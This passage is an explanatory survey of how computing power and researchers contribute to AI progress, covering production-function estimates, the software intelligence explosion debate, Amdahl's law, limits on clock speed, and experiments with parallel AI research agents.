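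Later evidence on image recognition, Brooks's main example, favors Sutton. Several of the largest image networks in Erdil and Besiroglu's data are Vision Transformers, which have much less built-in knowledge about images than convolutional networks do. In Karpathy's test at the scale of 1989, the convolutional network did better. Built-in knowledge therefore mattered less when compute was plentiful, as Sutton's argument predicts. Brooks's forecast about hardware has also been wrong so far, mainly because companies bought far more chips than expected in 2019.

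Brooks was right about the human work, though. If better data account for most recent software progress, people have been putting their knowledge into training sets instead of programs. Surge AI, which supplies such data, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025. Sutton's essay also leaves out projects that used a lot of computation and failed, so it cannot show how much progress a given increase in compute will bring.

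### An estimate that includes researchers

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, tried to give people and machines their separate shares. They treat computing power as an input to research, so in principle their estimate includes its help in finding new methods. Their formula is

research output = A × compute^0.2 × researchers^0.8,

where A stands for productivity. The exponents are output elasticities: 1% more compute raises output by 0.2%, and 1% more researchers raises it by 0.8%. Doubling the compute therefore adds about 15% to output, the same as hiring 19% more researchers.

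They nevertheless call Moore's law the main driver of progress, because computing power has grown much faster than the number of researchers. If compute doubles every two years, it doubles five times in a decade. With a 15% gain from each doubling, that is enough to double research output. The numbers of AI papers and patents have doubled about every ten years, and the formula fits these records reasonably well over five decades.

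It fits recent progress less well. An index that Douglas and Verstyuk built from thousands of AI benchmarks doubles every two and a half to three years. They suspect they underestimated the growth of compute in AI research because they assumed AI's share of all computing stayed constant. NVIDIA's revenue rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

Douglas and Verstyuk also took their exponents from outside AI, using the accounts of the American research and development industry, where about 80% of the value produced goes to employees. In a competitive market, an input's share of income should equal its elasticity, which is the exponent here. But at the leading AI companies, chips and computing time take 54% to 62% of total spending. If those shares were the right exponents for compute, doubling compute would raise research output by 45% to 54% instead of 15%.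 However, part of that spending goes to serving customers rather than research.

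## Economic models of research: computing power and researchers as inputs

Douglas and Verstyuk's formula is a production function, an equation that calculates output from the amount of each input. Their exponents make researchers four times as important as compute. Other economists and AI forecasters put different numbers into similar equations, and some use equations in which a shortage of one input limits how much the other can contribute. Depending on the equation and numbers used, a huge increase in computing power would speed up AI research by a factor of several hundred or not at all.

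### A laboratory with two inputs

Suppose a laboratory makes software progress with two inputs. Research labour, L, is the work of thinking of ideas, writing code and interpreting results. Experiment compute, E, runs the trials. If E, L and the pace of progress all equal 1 today, the usual equation is

pace of progress = [a × E^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The weight a, between 0 and 1, measures how much compute matters at the start, when 1% more experiment compute speeds up progress by a%. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists more often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. This is called the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function because σ doesn't depend on the amounts of the inputs.

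When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a laboratory with enough of one can manage with little of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements. Adding more of one input then helps less and less, and the amount of the other limits how far progress can go. At σ = 0 they are perfect complements, like taxis and drivers, and the rate of progress depends only on the scarcer one.

At exactly σ = 1, where ρ is zero, the equation turns into the simpler Cobb–Douglas form that Douglas and Verstyuk used:

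pace of progress = E^a × L^(1 − a).

This has no ceiling. Every doubling of compute multiplies the pace by the same factor, 2^a.

### A thousand times more experiment compute

Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), uses the Cobb–Douglas form with an exponent of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. With these exponents, a laboratory with a thousand times more experiment compute and the same staff would progress 1000^0.45, or about 22, times faster. Greenblatt also finds compute exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would make progress about 8 and 126 times faster, respectively.

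Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put the exponent for compute at about 0.67, based on their guess that AI companies spend 59% to 75% of their research money on it. Thomas Kwa's forecasting model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives compute a larger role, 65% to 88% of the combined weight, but Kwa calls the inputs "basically educated guesses".

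| Assumption | Speedup from 1,000 times more experiment compute | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ = 2.58), equal weights | 330 | None |
| Cobb–Douglas, compute exponent 0.67 | 100 | None |
| Cobb–Douglas, compute exponent 0.45 | 22 | None |
| Mild complements (ρ = −0.2), equal weights | 10 | 32 |
| Stronger complements (ρ = −0.4), equal weights | 5 | 6 |
| Cobb–Douglas, compute exponent 0.2 | 4 | None |
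| Perfect complements, in balance at the start | 1 | 1 |

Douglas and Verstyuk's exponent of 0.2 is probably too low for AI companies. The other rows differ mostly because the example goes far beyond anything observed. Greenblatt trusts his exponents only for increases of less than about thirtyfold. A thirtyfold increase speeds up progress 4.6 times with his exponents and 4.1 times with ρ = −0.2, so the choice between them hardly matters for a change of that size.

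The example holds labour fixed, but AI systems now do part of the research, and they run on computers too. If they did all of it, faster computers would raise both inputs. A thousandfold increase in both makes progress a thousand times faster in every row of the table. This assumes the extra speed is serial. Greenblatt notes that parallel compute helps less, though he doubts this makes much difference in practice.

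The laboratory could also train larger models. Greenblatt attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs and two-thirds to better algorithms. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports, a thousandfold increase in training compute would equal a little over four years of growth in compute, in addition to any gain from faster research. The benefit might be greater if software improvements depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either training compute or algorithmic quality, whichever is smaller. If algorithmic quality is much greater than training compute, ten times more compute makes the models a hundred times more capable.

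A faster pace of research would not last unless the inputs kept growing, because the easiest improvements come first. Suppose software efficiency triples every year, and the effort needed for each further 1% gain is proportional to the efficiency already reached. If research effort jumps 22-fold and then stays constant, efficiency rises 22-fold in about ten months instead of nearly three years. By then the pace has fallen back to a tripling every year, and it keeps falling. A single large improvement in hardware would therefore bring forward a few years of software progress, but a lasting speedup would require hardware that keeps improving.

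### What four companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for leading AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations of staff, wages, computing prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If companies can easily replace researchers with compute, they should have bought far more compute per employee, and the size of that shift gives σ.

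The result depends on what counts as the input. When Whitfill and Wu used the amount of compute, they estimated an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. Compute's share of spending rose as compute got cheaper. If the two were complements, that share would have fallen, because a company would have needed only a little more compute to keep the inputs in balance.

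They then repeated the calculation using the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments have become more expensive because the models grew faster than computing prices fell. If training runs grow fivefold a year and a dollar buys 1.4 times more computing each year, an experiment one-hundredth the size of the largest run costs about 3.6 times more each year. Companies kept paying for these experiments, which suggests that they could not use more researchers instead. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

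In the second version, if a company gets a thousand times more computing power and uses it to make both its experiments and its largest models a thousand times bigger, its software research is no faster, because it can still run only as many large experiments as before. Its models would still improve because they are bigger. To speed up the research, the company would have to hold back some of the new computing power from its largest training runs.

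The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, based on one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the assumption weakens the second estimate most, because it makes the number of large experiments the same for every company in every year. It also puts training compute on both sides of the fitted equation, so its close fit to the data is not very informative.

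The first estimate is also sensitive to how computing prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make computing power and researchers complements instead of substitutes. The second estimate stayed close to or below zero in all their checks, but every check used the one-third assumption or something close to it.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider the evidence mixed because it is unclear whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

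### Whether AI researchers would run out of compute

Most of this work comes from a debate about the opposite case, in which labour becomes abundant and hardware stays the same. If AI systems could do all AI research, companies could run millions of them, and each improvement in software would make the next one come sooner. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion. The main objection is that AI researchers would have to wait for experiments, as human researchers do. When the weights are equal, the equation gives the same limit whichever input grows, so at ρ = −0.2 even unlimited labour could make progress only 32 times faster.

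Tom Davidson argues against the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit the speedup to somewhere between 2 and 100 times. For American manufacturing, ρ is about −0.4 and the limit is about 6. Davidson thinks these numbers are a poor guide to AI research:

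- Most studies cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas automation could change it by many orders of magnitude.
- They count workers, but AI researchers could also become smarter and think faster. Eight AI researchers in a survey that Davidson cites gave a median guess that progress would be six times faster if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee.
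- Estimates over longer periods find weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise around whichever input is plentiful. Fast AI systems might do this in days or weeks.
- A factory cannot test a small version of a washing machine and learn how to make the full-size one cheaply. AI researchers can run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and make the code more efficient.
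- Some ways of improving AI need few large experiments, such as writing better software around an existing model. It would be enough for one of them to work.

Davidson also argues that researchers need experiments, and that better algorithms reduce the computing power each one takes. If software becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments with models of a given ability on the same chips. This argument fails if the experiments have to stay close in size to the largest training runs. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet software progress did not slow.

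That is good evidence against perfect complements, but weaker evidence against milder complementarity, because the number of researchers grew quickly in the same years and could have made up for some of the loss. The records of software progress are also too sparse to rule out a moderate slowdown.

The limit of 32 also depends on the starting point. It assumes equal weights, which mean that laboratories are about equally short of labour and compute today, but they may already be much shorter of one. Suppose they are short of compute, so that 1% more compute would speed up progress by 0.8% and 1% more labour by only 0.2%. With ρ still at −0.2, unlimited labour would make progress only three times faster, while a thousand times more compute would make it almost a hundred times faster. If they are short of labour to the same degree, a thousand times more compute would make progress only a little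 more than twice as fast. High salaries for top researchers and constant demand for chips suggest that neither input has become nearly worthless, but they do not show that the weights are equal.

The history of AI since AlexNet is also evidence against compute and researchers being strong complements. Over that period, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by many more orders of magnitude than the number of researchers. If each input were nearly useless without the other, companies should by now be spending a small and falling share of their budgets on compute. This argument does not apply to the version with large experiments, because the number of large experiments has not grown in this way.

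Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He estimates a 10% to 40% chance that, despite a shortage of compute, effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. If ρ is close to zero, faster computers are less necessary for progress, but they are more useful to a laboratory that gets them because a fixed staff can do more with the extra compute.

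Forecasters also disagree about whether to set ρ at exactly zero. The AI Futures Model, a forecast of AI development, uses a median of −0.15, partly because the Cobb–Douglas form implies that a fixed staff with infinite compute would make infinitely fast progress. In METR's note, Kwa argues that this implication is less absurd than it sounds. He guesses that developers with infinite compute could reach superhuman AI in days or weeks, and might then take only months to find algorithms that would take people billions of years to find at today's level of compute. He also notes that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period he forecasts, so the choice of ρ makes little difference to his results.

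### When progress would sustain itself

Better AI systems do more research, which produces better AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong this loop must be for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or hardware. They multiply three elasticities, and the loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of software efficiency on capability) > 1.

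The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham's team assumes that both triple each year, which gives a return of 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks, and estimate from past models that one more point takes about 15% more effective compute. With a return of 1, a 15% gain in efficiency takes 15% more research effort. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if each point makes research at least 15% more productive.

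To estimate the actual gain, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of the required 15%. Meeting the condition over that period would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

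Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham's team thinks the fourfold figure is an overestimate. Greenblatt disputes it too, and guesses that AI help was equivalent to everyone working about 1.55 times faster. Faster staff also don't speed up the experiments, so with Greenblatt's exponents, a fourfold gain in labour makes research only 2.15 times faster, or about 5% per point. His own 1.55 figure gives 1.5% per point. However, all these figures are averages since early 2025, and the effect of each new point seems to be growing.

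The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's current best guess, and inputs still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% figure. But inputs have probably grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The conclusion that the loop was not yet self-sustaining therefore rests on old growth rates and a survey that probably overstated the gains.

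The calculation holds hardware constant, so it leaves out a slower loop in which better AI earns more money, which buys more chips. Cunningham's team describes this loop but lacks the data to estimate it. If compute for experiments is a strong complement to AI labour, the effect of capability on research effort will also fall as AI improves, and a loop that starts to accelerate could stall until more chips arrive.

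Ho and Whitfill used the numbers of published papers to estimate returns to research in three fields of AI. The estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, high enough for progress to accelerate if labour is the only input. But if compute is also an input, with an exponent of about two-thirds, AI labour can increase only the remaining third of the input. The returns then shrink to a third of those estimates, all below 1, and software progress would fade unless hardware grew.

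Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, looks at the compute that runs AI researchers instead of the compute for their experiments. Earlier models assume that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore sets two conditions. The range of research tasks AI can do has to grow fast enough, or the tasks left to people will slow down the research as a whole. AI's efficiency also has to improve fast enough, or a fixed number of chips will have to cover more and more tasks.

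Each condition requires its own return to exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but both ranges are wide and include values below 1. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random, though Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. In this model, doubling the number of chips helps research as much as doubling efficiency, so more hardware would help with efficiency, the more likely obstacle. However, the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it cannot show whether the AI researchers would have to wait for results.

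### If compute grows more slowly

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats experiment compute as the only input to software progress. It uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months, while OpenAI's research and training compute also grew at a steady rate. In the paper's model, the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon.

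They applied this to OpenAI's spending plans, under which compute growth slows after about 2028. AI would then complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. This delay is longer because AI starts further from the goal, so more of the remaining progress falls in the period of slow growth.

To check the model, they compared language models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Time horizons rose fairly steadily with training compute over about four orders of magnitude. This supports the link between training compute and capability, but it does not test the assumption that matters most here, that experiments alone drive software progress. If labour matters too, the forecast still holds if labour growth slows along with compute growth, but growing numbers of AI researchers would shorten the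 delay.

The forecast's dates already look late. According to METR figures that Tadepalli uses, the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. A slowdown in compute could still delay later milestones, and the forecast is probably best read as an upper estimate of the delay's length.

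### What nobody has measured

All these models require data on how companies divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI researchers. Estimates of total spending on research compute cover only a few companies and do not show how it changed over time. In Tadepalli's simulations, the rate of recent progress in software efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs together.

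Spending data would help set the weights, but would not show how well one input can replace the other. To measure this, Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. They also suggest testing how well methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. Such experiments would be expensive with the largest models, and only a few companies could run them.

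Cunningham's team proposes a cheaper substitute, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The answers would show whether the two inputs are perfect complements, because then neither doubling would help much without the other. But they could not distinguish between milder cases. With equal weights on the two inputs, doubling compute speeds up progress by 41% in the Cobb–Douglas form and by 40% at ρ = −0.2, a difference far too small for a manager to guess. With a hundred times more compute, progress is ten times as fast in the Cobb–Douglas form and six times as fast at ρ = −0.2, so a useful experiment would have to change compute budgets by a very large factor.

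## Faster processors compared with more processors

For jobs with steps that must run in order, one chip that is ten times faster is more useful than ten ordinary chips, because extra chips add throughput but not serial speed. Economic models of research usually treat the two as equal, since they count compute as a single quantity.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes one chip 100 days. Ten days of the work have to run in order, and any number of chips can share the other 90. Ten chips finish in 10 + 90/10 = 19 days, 5.3 times as fast as one chip. A hundred chips need 10.9 days, and no number of chips can finish in less than 10. A single chip that is ten times faster takes 10 days, because it speeds up the sequential part too.

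In general, if s is the sequential share of the work and N chips divide the rest equally, the time falls from 1 to s + (1 − s)/N. The speedup is therefore

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N),

which approaches 1/s as N grows.

| Sequential share | 10 chips | 100 chips | Unlimited chips | One chip ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 | 10 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 40% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 |

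Sequential work limits how much extra processors can speed up a program. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, although the paper behind it has no equations. In *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, Amdahl (1967), then a computer designer at IBM, estimated that computers spent 40% of their instructions on managing data, which seemed to be sequential work. A specialised machine might halve that share but could hardly cut it by two-thirds, so extra processors would make a program at most five to seven times faster. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed improves by nearly as much.

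That conclusion applies to a job of fixed size. In a larger job, the sequential part may stay the same while the rest grows. If the project has 9,000 days of divisible work and still 10 days of sequential work, a hundred chips finish it in 100 days, 90 times as fast as one chip. Justin Rattner of Intel makes the same point in a note to the 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper. AI companies have mostly used extra chips to train larger models instead of finishing the same models sooner.

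### Why clock speeds stopped rising

In 1967, a faster processor also gave more speed for a given amount of hardware than a second processor did. Amdahl reported that a machine with twice the hardware ran about four times as fast, while two processors sharing a memory needed 2.2 times the hardware and ran only 1.8 times as fast. For decades afterwards, programmers could wait for faster processors. UMSL's *Moore's Law*, a university course page, puts the wait for a tenfold gain at six to eight years, whereas dividing the work among ten machines requires no wait.

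Waiting for faster processors no longer helps sequential programs much. A processor can complete one simple step of a chain in each tick of its clock. Intel's fastest desktop processors went from 16 million ticks a second (16 MHz) in 1985 to 3.8 billion (3.8 GHz) in 2004, an increase of nearly 240 times. By 2024 they had reached 6.2 GHz, only 1.6 times the 2004 speed. Designers have also made each core do more per tick, so sequential programs have sped up more than the clock has since 2004, but far more slowly than they did before then.

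Heat caused the slowdown. The power that a chip uses for switching is roughly

power = C × V² × f,

where C is the electrical charge its parts hold per volt, V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. Until the mid-2000s, each new generation of transistors was about 30% smaller in length and width, so twice as many fitted in the same area. C and V also fell by about 30% per transistor. Manufacturers could therefore raise the clock speed by 40% without making the chip hotter.

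Then the voltage almost stopped falling, because transistors designed for very low voltages leak current even when they are off. At a constant voltage, shrinking the transistors and raising the clock speed as before would have doubled the heat from each square millimetre, so manufacturers kept the clock speed nearly flat and used the extra transistors for more cores. A higher clock speed also usually needs a higher voltage, so power rises roughly with the cube of speed. Doubling a chip's clock speed can multiply its power by eight, while adding a second chip only doubles the total power.

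From 2017 to 2022, the throughput of NVIDIA's AI chips rose about eightfold, while their clock speed rose only 20%. The V100 (2017) performs 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on 16-bit matrix multiplication at 1.53 GHz, and the H100 (2022) performs 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at 1.83 GHz.

In large AI systems, though, starting operations, moving data and exchanging results cause more delay than the clock. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that a matrix multiplication shared among many chips takes at least 9 microseconds, or over 16,000 ticks of an H100's clock, and most of that time goes on these steps. Engineers could therefore make serial computation much faster with shorter connections, faster memory and less waiting between operations, even if transistors switched no faster. Distance still sets a limit, since light travels less than five centimetres in one tick at 6.2 GHz and signals on a chip are much slower.

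### Problems that may need many steps

How much this distinction matters depends on how many problems must be solved one step at a time. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that many important problems must be, including mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and planning. They compare many easy Sudoku puzzles with one hard puzzle that takes the same total work. Adding processors gets the easy puzzles done sooner because many blanks can be filled independently, but it helps little with the hard puzzle, where each blank depends on others.

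The formal version describes a computation as a circuit of simple logical operations. The circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of dependent operations, and its width is the number of operations that can run at the same time. Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if a circuit of manageable width can solve it with a depth that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's size. For a million inputs the logarithm is about 20, so the depth might be 20 or 400 instead of a million. If no such circuit exists, the problem is inherently serial. A shallower circuit may still solve it, but the width can grow exponentially, making the circuit far too wide to build.

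Parts of the case have been proved mathematically. Earlier researchers showed that a Transformer of fixed depth, producing a single token, can solve only parallel problems. When it writes out its reasoning, each token depends on earlier ones, so longer reasoning adds depth and removes this restriction. Liu and colleagues proved that extra steps do not remove the restriction for diffusion models, a common type of image generator that refines its output over many steps. They also constructed decision problems in which even an approximately optimal strategy is inherently serial.

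Every claim that a particular problem is serial assumes that some problems with reasonably fast solutions have no efficient parallel solution. Most computer scientists believe this, but it is unproved. If it is true, evaluating a large logic circuit is inherently serial. The claim that ordinary mathematical questions are also inherently serial is a conjecture. A school arithmetic problem resembles a circuit because some quantities depend on others, but most actual questions may have shortcuts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern the hardest cases, and that an approximate parallel solution may be good enough in practice.

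The cited experiments favour depth. On mathematics questions, one long chain of reasoning beat a majority vote among several shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. In a simulated robot-control task, a network with 8 layers of 256 neurons did better than one with 4 layers of 4,096. These results show that sequential steps are valuable, but not that they are irreplaceable.

Liu and colleagues recommend developing processors that run at higher clock speeds and move less data, alongside today's parallel chips. They cite the Cerebras CS-3, built around a single chip the size of a silicon wafer, as an example of hardware with very fast memory access. The case for such machines does not depend on the full hypothesis, because a model that reasons in long chains has to finish each token before starting the next on any hardware, whether or not a cleverer parallel method exists.

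### Experiments that wait for earlier ones

Research projects also have sequential parts. A laboratory that waits for the results of each week-long experiment before designing the next can complete only 52 rounds a year, however many chips it has. A long training run delays even more work, because researchers cannot study how a new model responds to further training until the model exists.

More GPUs let AI research agents run more experiments, but more experiments do not bring proportionally more progress. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs about eight times as many experiments on eight GPUs as on one, because no GPU waits for another to finish. On a set of machine-learning competitions, the agents ranked above 81.5% of entrants after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72 hours. In *AutoScientists* (2026), four GPUs cut the average time per experiment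 on Karpathy's nanochat by a factor of only 2.18. If Amdahl's law explains that whole shortfall, 28% of the work was sequential and no number of GPUs could have given more than a 3.6-fold speedup.

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports that four agents working in parallel beat one agent on three of four tasks, by 21% on one of them, but did no better on a nanochat research task. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three automated laboratories running in parallel wrote 120 papers for $280 and reached 79.8% accuracy, while a single laboratory wrote 40 papers for $92 and reached 78.2%. The parallel laboratories made progress sooner but sometimes repeated one another's experiments.

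Faster thinking does not speed up research much if the experiments stay slow. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) measured three AI agents on whole research projects and found that experiments took 67% to 83% of the time. By Amdahl's law, infinitely fast thinking would have made the projects only 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast, while infinitely fast experiments would have made them three to six times as fast. However, when one of the agents repeated the projects with eight H100s instead of one older GPU, on a matched budget, its papers scored slightly lower on average.

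### How far research can be divided

Automation might give companies millions of AI researchers, but the pace of progress would depend on how many could usefully work at once. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) and an accompanying paper that standard growth models get this wrong. In those models, each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by a constant proportion, without limit, so a robot factory with enough researchers could double its productivity in ten minutes. Trammell points out that the engineers would still have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

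Trammell adds another input, parallelisation technology, which covers the tools and methods for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. An accurate simulator of the factory would be one example, and Anthropic's software for teams of AI agents is another. In the model,

effective research effort = min(research inputs, parallelisation technology).

Once AI does the research, the pace of progress depends on how fast parallelisation technology improves. If it improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the standard forecasts hold. If it improves more slowly than the inputs but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without limit, though more slowly. If it can sustain only ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate does not keep rising. An estimated return to research above 1 is therefore not enough to predict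 an intelligence explosion.

The evidence for this model is mainly reasoning about how research works. Trammell thinks that a shortage of research inputs has usually been the tighter limit, and that AI systems will be easier to coordinate than people because copies can share their knowledge and records directly. But only advances such as faster chips can shorten the chain of steps in a training run. Copies of one model also tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Trammell concludes that limits on parallel work need not delay an explosion, but that nobody has properly measured them.

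To measure them, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time. Wang, Chen and colleagues reported a similar experiment in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (November 2026). They gave a fairly small language model 12 tasks, including machine-learning problems and writing faster GPU programs, with a 12-hour limit and automatic scoring. When the agents worked alone and the experimenters kept the best result, 50 agents achieved 81% to 100% of the gain that 100 agents did.

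If scores follow a bell curve, each tenfold increase in agents raises the best score by less than the one before. The best of 10 attempts is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above it and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above it.

Sharing a forum helped agents, but only up to a certain team size. On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried large teams, a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64. Ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%, and across all 12 tasks they beat 100 agents working alone by an average of 27%. Appointing one agent as manager made teams worse. These results support Trammell's claim that how agents coordinate affects how many can be useful. They are weaker evidence about leading models, or about research whose results can't be scored automatically.

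### Fewer, faster AI researchers

Tom Davidson has pointed out that an AI laboratory can avoid some of these losses. If parallel work is inefficient, it can use the same compute to run fewer copies of its AI researcher at a higher speed. The more inefficient parallel work is, the greater the advantage. A simple formula makes this concrete:

pace of research = speed × copies^λ.

Here λ (lambda) is 1 if researchers never hinder one another and 0 if extra copies are useless. Ten copies at ten times human speed make twice as much progress as 100 copies at human speed if λ is 0.7, and five times as much if λ is 0.3.

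On present hardware, splitting a language model across eight B200 chips makes it only about 3.2 times faster for one user, but the same chips could run eight times as many copies. Eight times as many copies would raise the pace of research 1.9-fold at λ = 0.3 and 4.3-fold at λ = 0.7, so fewer, faster researchers are the better choice at λ = 0.3 but not at λ = 0.7. The break-even value of λ is about 0.57, and shorter delays between the chips would raise it.

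Both values of λ are guesses from *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, which uses 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 researchers and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. The post imagines three companies with the same total compute. The first has 800 typical researchers for a week, the second has 4,000 researchers for a year, and the third has 200,000 excellent researchers for 50 years, which represents AI systems that work 50 times faster than people. The post argues that if the second company would achieve at least ten times as much as the first, the third should have a similar advantage over the second. Its best guess for the third company's advantage is about 20 times.

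That guess roughly fits the formula. Fifty times the speed and 50 times the number of researchers make labour about 160 times more effective at λ = 0.3. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, research becomes about 16 times faster, before counting the researchers' higher quality. But the comparison is designed to ignore how long experiments take. To a researcher who thinks 50 times faster, an experiment that runs overnight seems to take nearly a month. The speedup would be much smaller unless the laboratory could shrink its experiments or divide them among more chips.

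### The value of a gain in serial speed

If the computers in a fully automated laboratory became ten times faster in every respect, including memory and connections, thinking and experiments would both speed up and research would go ten times faster. If the laboratory instead had ten times as many ordinary chips, the formula gives a speedup of two to five times for the same range of λ. A tenfold gain in serial speed would therefore be worth about two to five times as much as the same gain in throughput.

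The gain is smaller in laboratories that depend on people. If people's work and decisions take half of the elapsed time, making the computers ten times faster speeds up research by a factor of only 1.8.

More chips can also still replace faster ones in the largest training runs. Under Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's assumptions, the maximum size of a run is proportional to the square of its duration. Even a one-week run could reach about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, several times the size they expected developers to reach around 2027, although the chips would be idle for much of the week. Reinforcement learning would benefit from serial speed right away, because a few long attempts can delay everything else.

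Serial speed matters most if AI systems repeatedly build their own successors. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. Suppose each cycle takes three months and doubles the efficiency of AI software. After a year, the software would be 16 times more efficient, or 256 times if the generation time were halved. To get the same result by using more chips in three-month cycles, each cycle would have to quadruple efficiency.

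The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an extreme version in 1985. If AI researchers did all the work of making computers faster, each doubling of computer speed would halve the time to the next. The doublings would take two years, then one, then six months, and the total would never exceed four years. Ord shows that growth without limit in a finite time requires the length of each cycle to shrink towards zero, however much each cycle adds. He considers that very unlikely, because improving AI involves cycles of very different lengths. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, training a better model takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Faster chips would shorten the computing in all of these cycles, but replacing the machines also involves building and testing physical equipment.

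## Company records, interviews and surveys

The effect of faster hardware on the pace of research depends on what laboratories are short of. The most direct evidence of that comes from their financial records and their staff. Leading companies spend heavily on compute for experiments. Some researchers at Anthropic say that compute and ideas now limit their work, and that programming no longer does. In 2022, by contrast, AI researchers as a whole worried more about talent and data than about compute. However, companies keep much of the relevant evidence secret, and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

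### What companies spend on research compute

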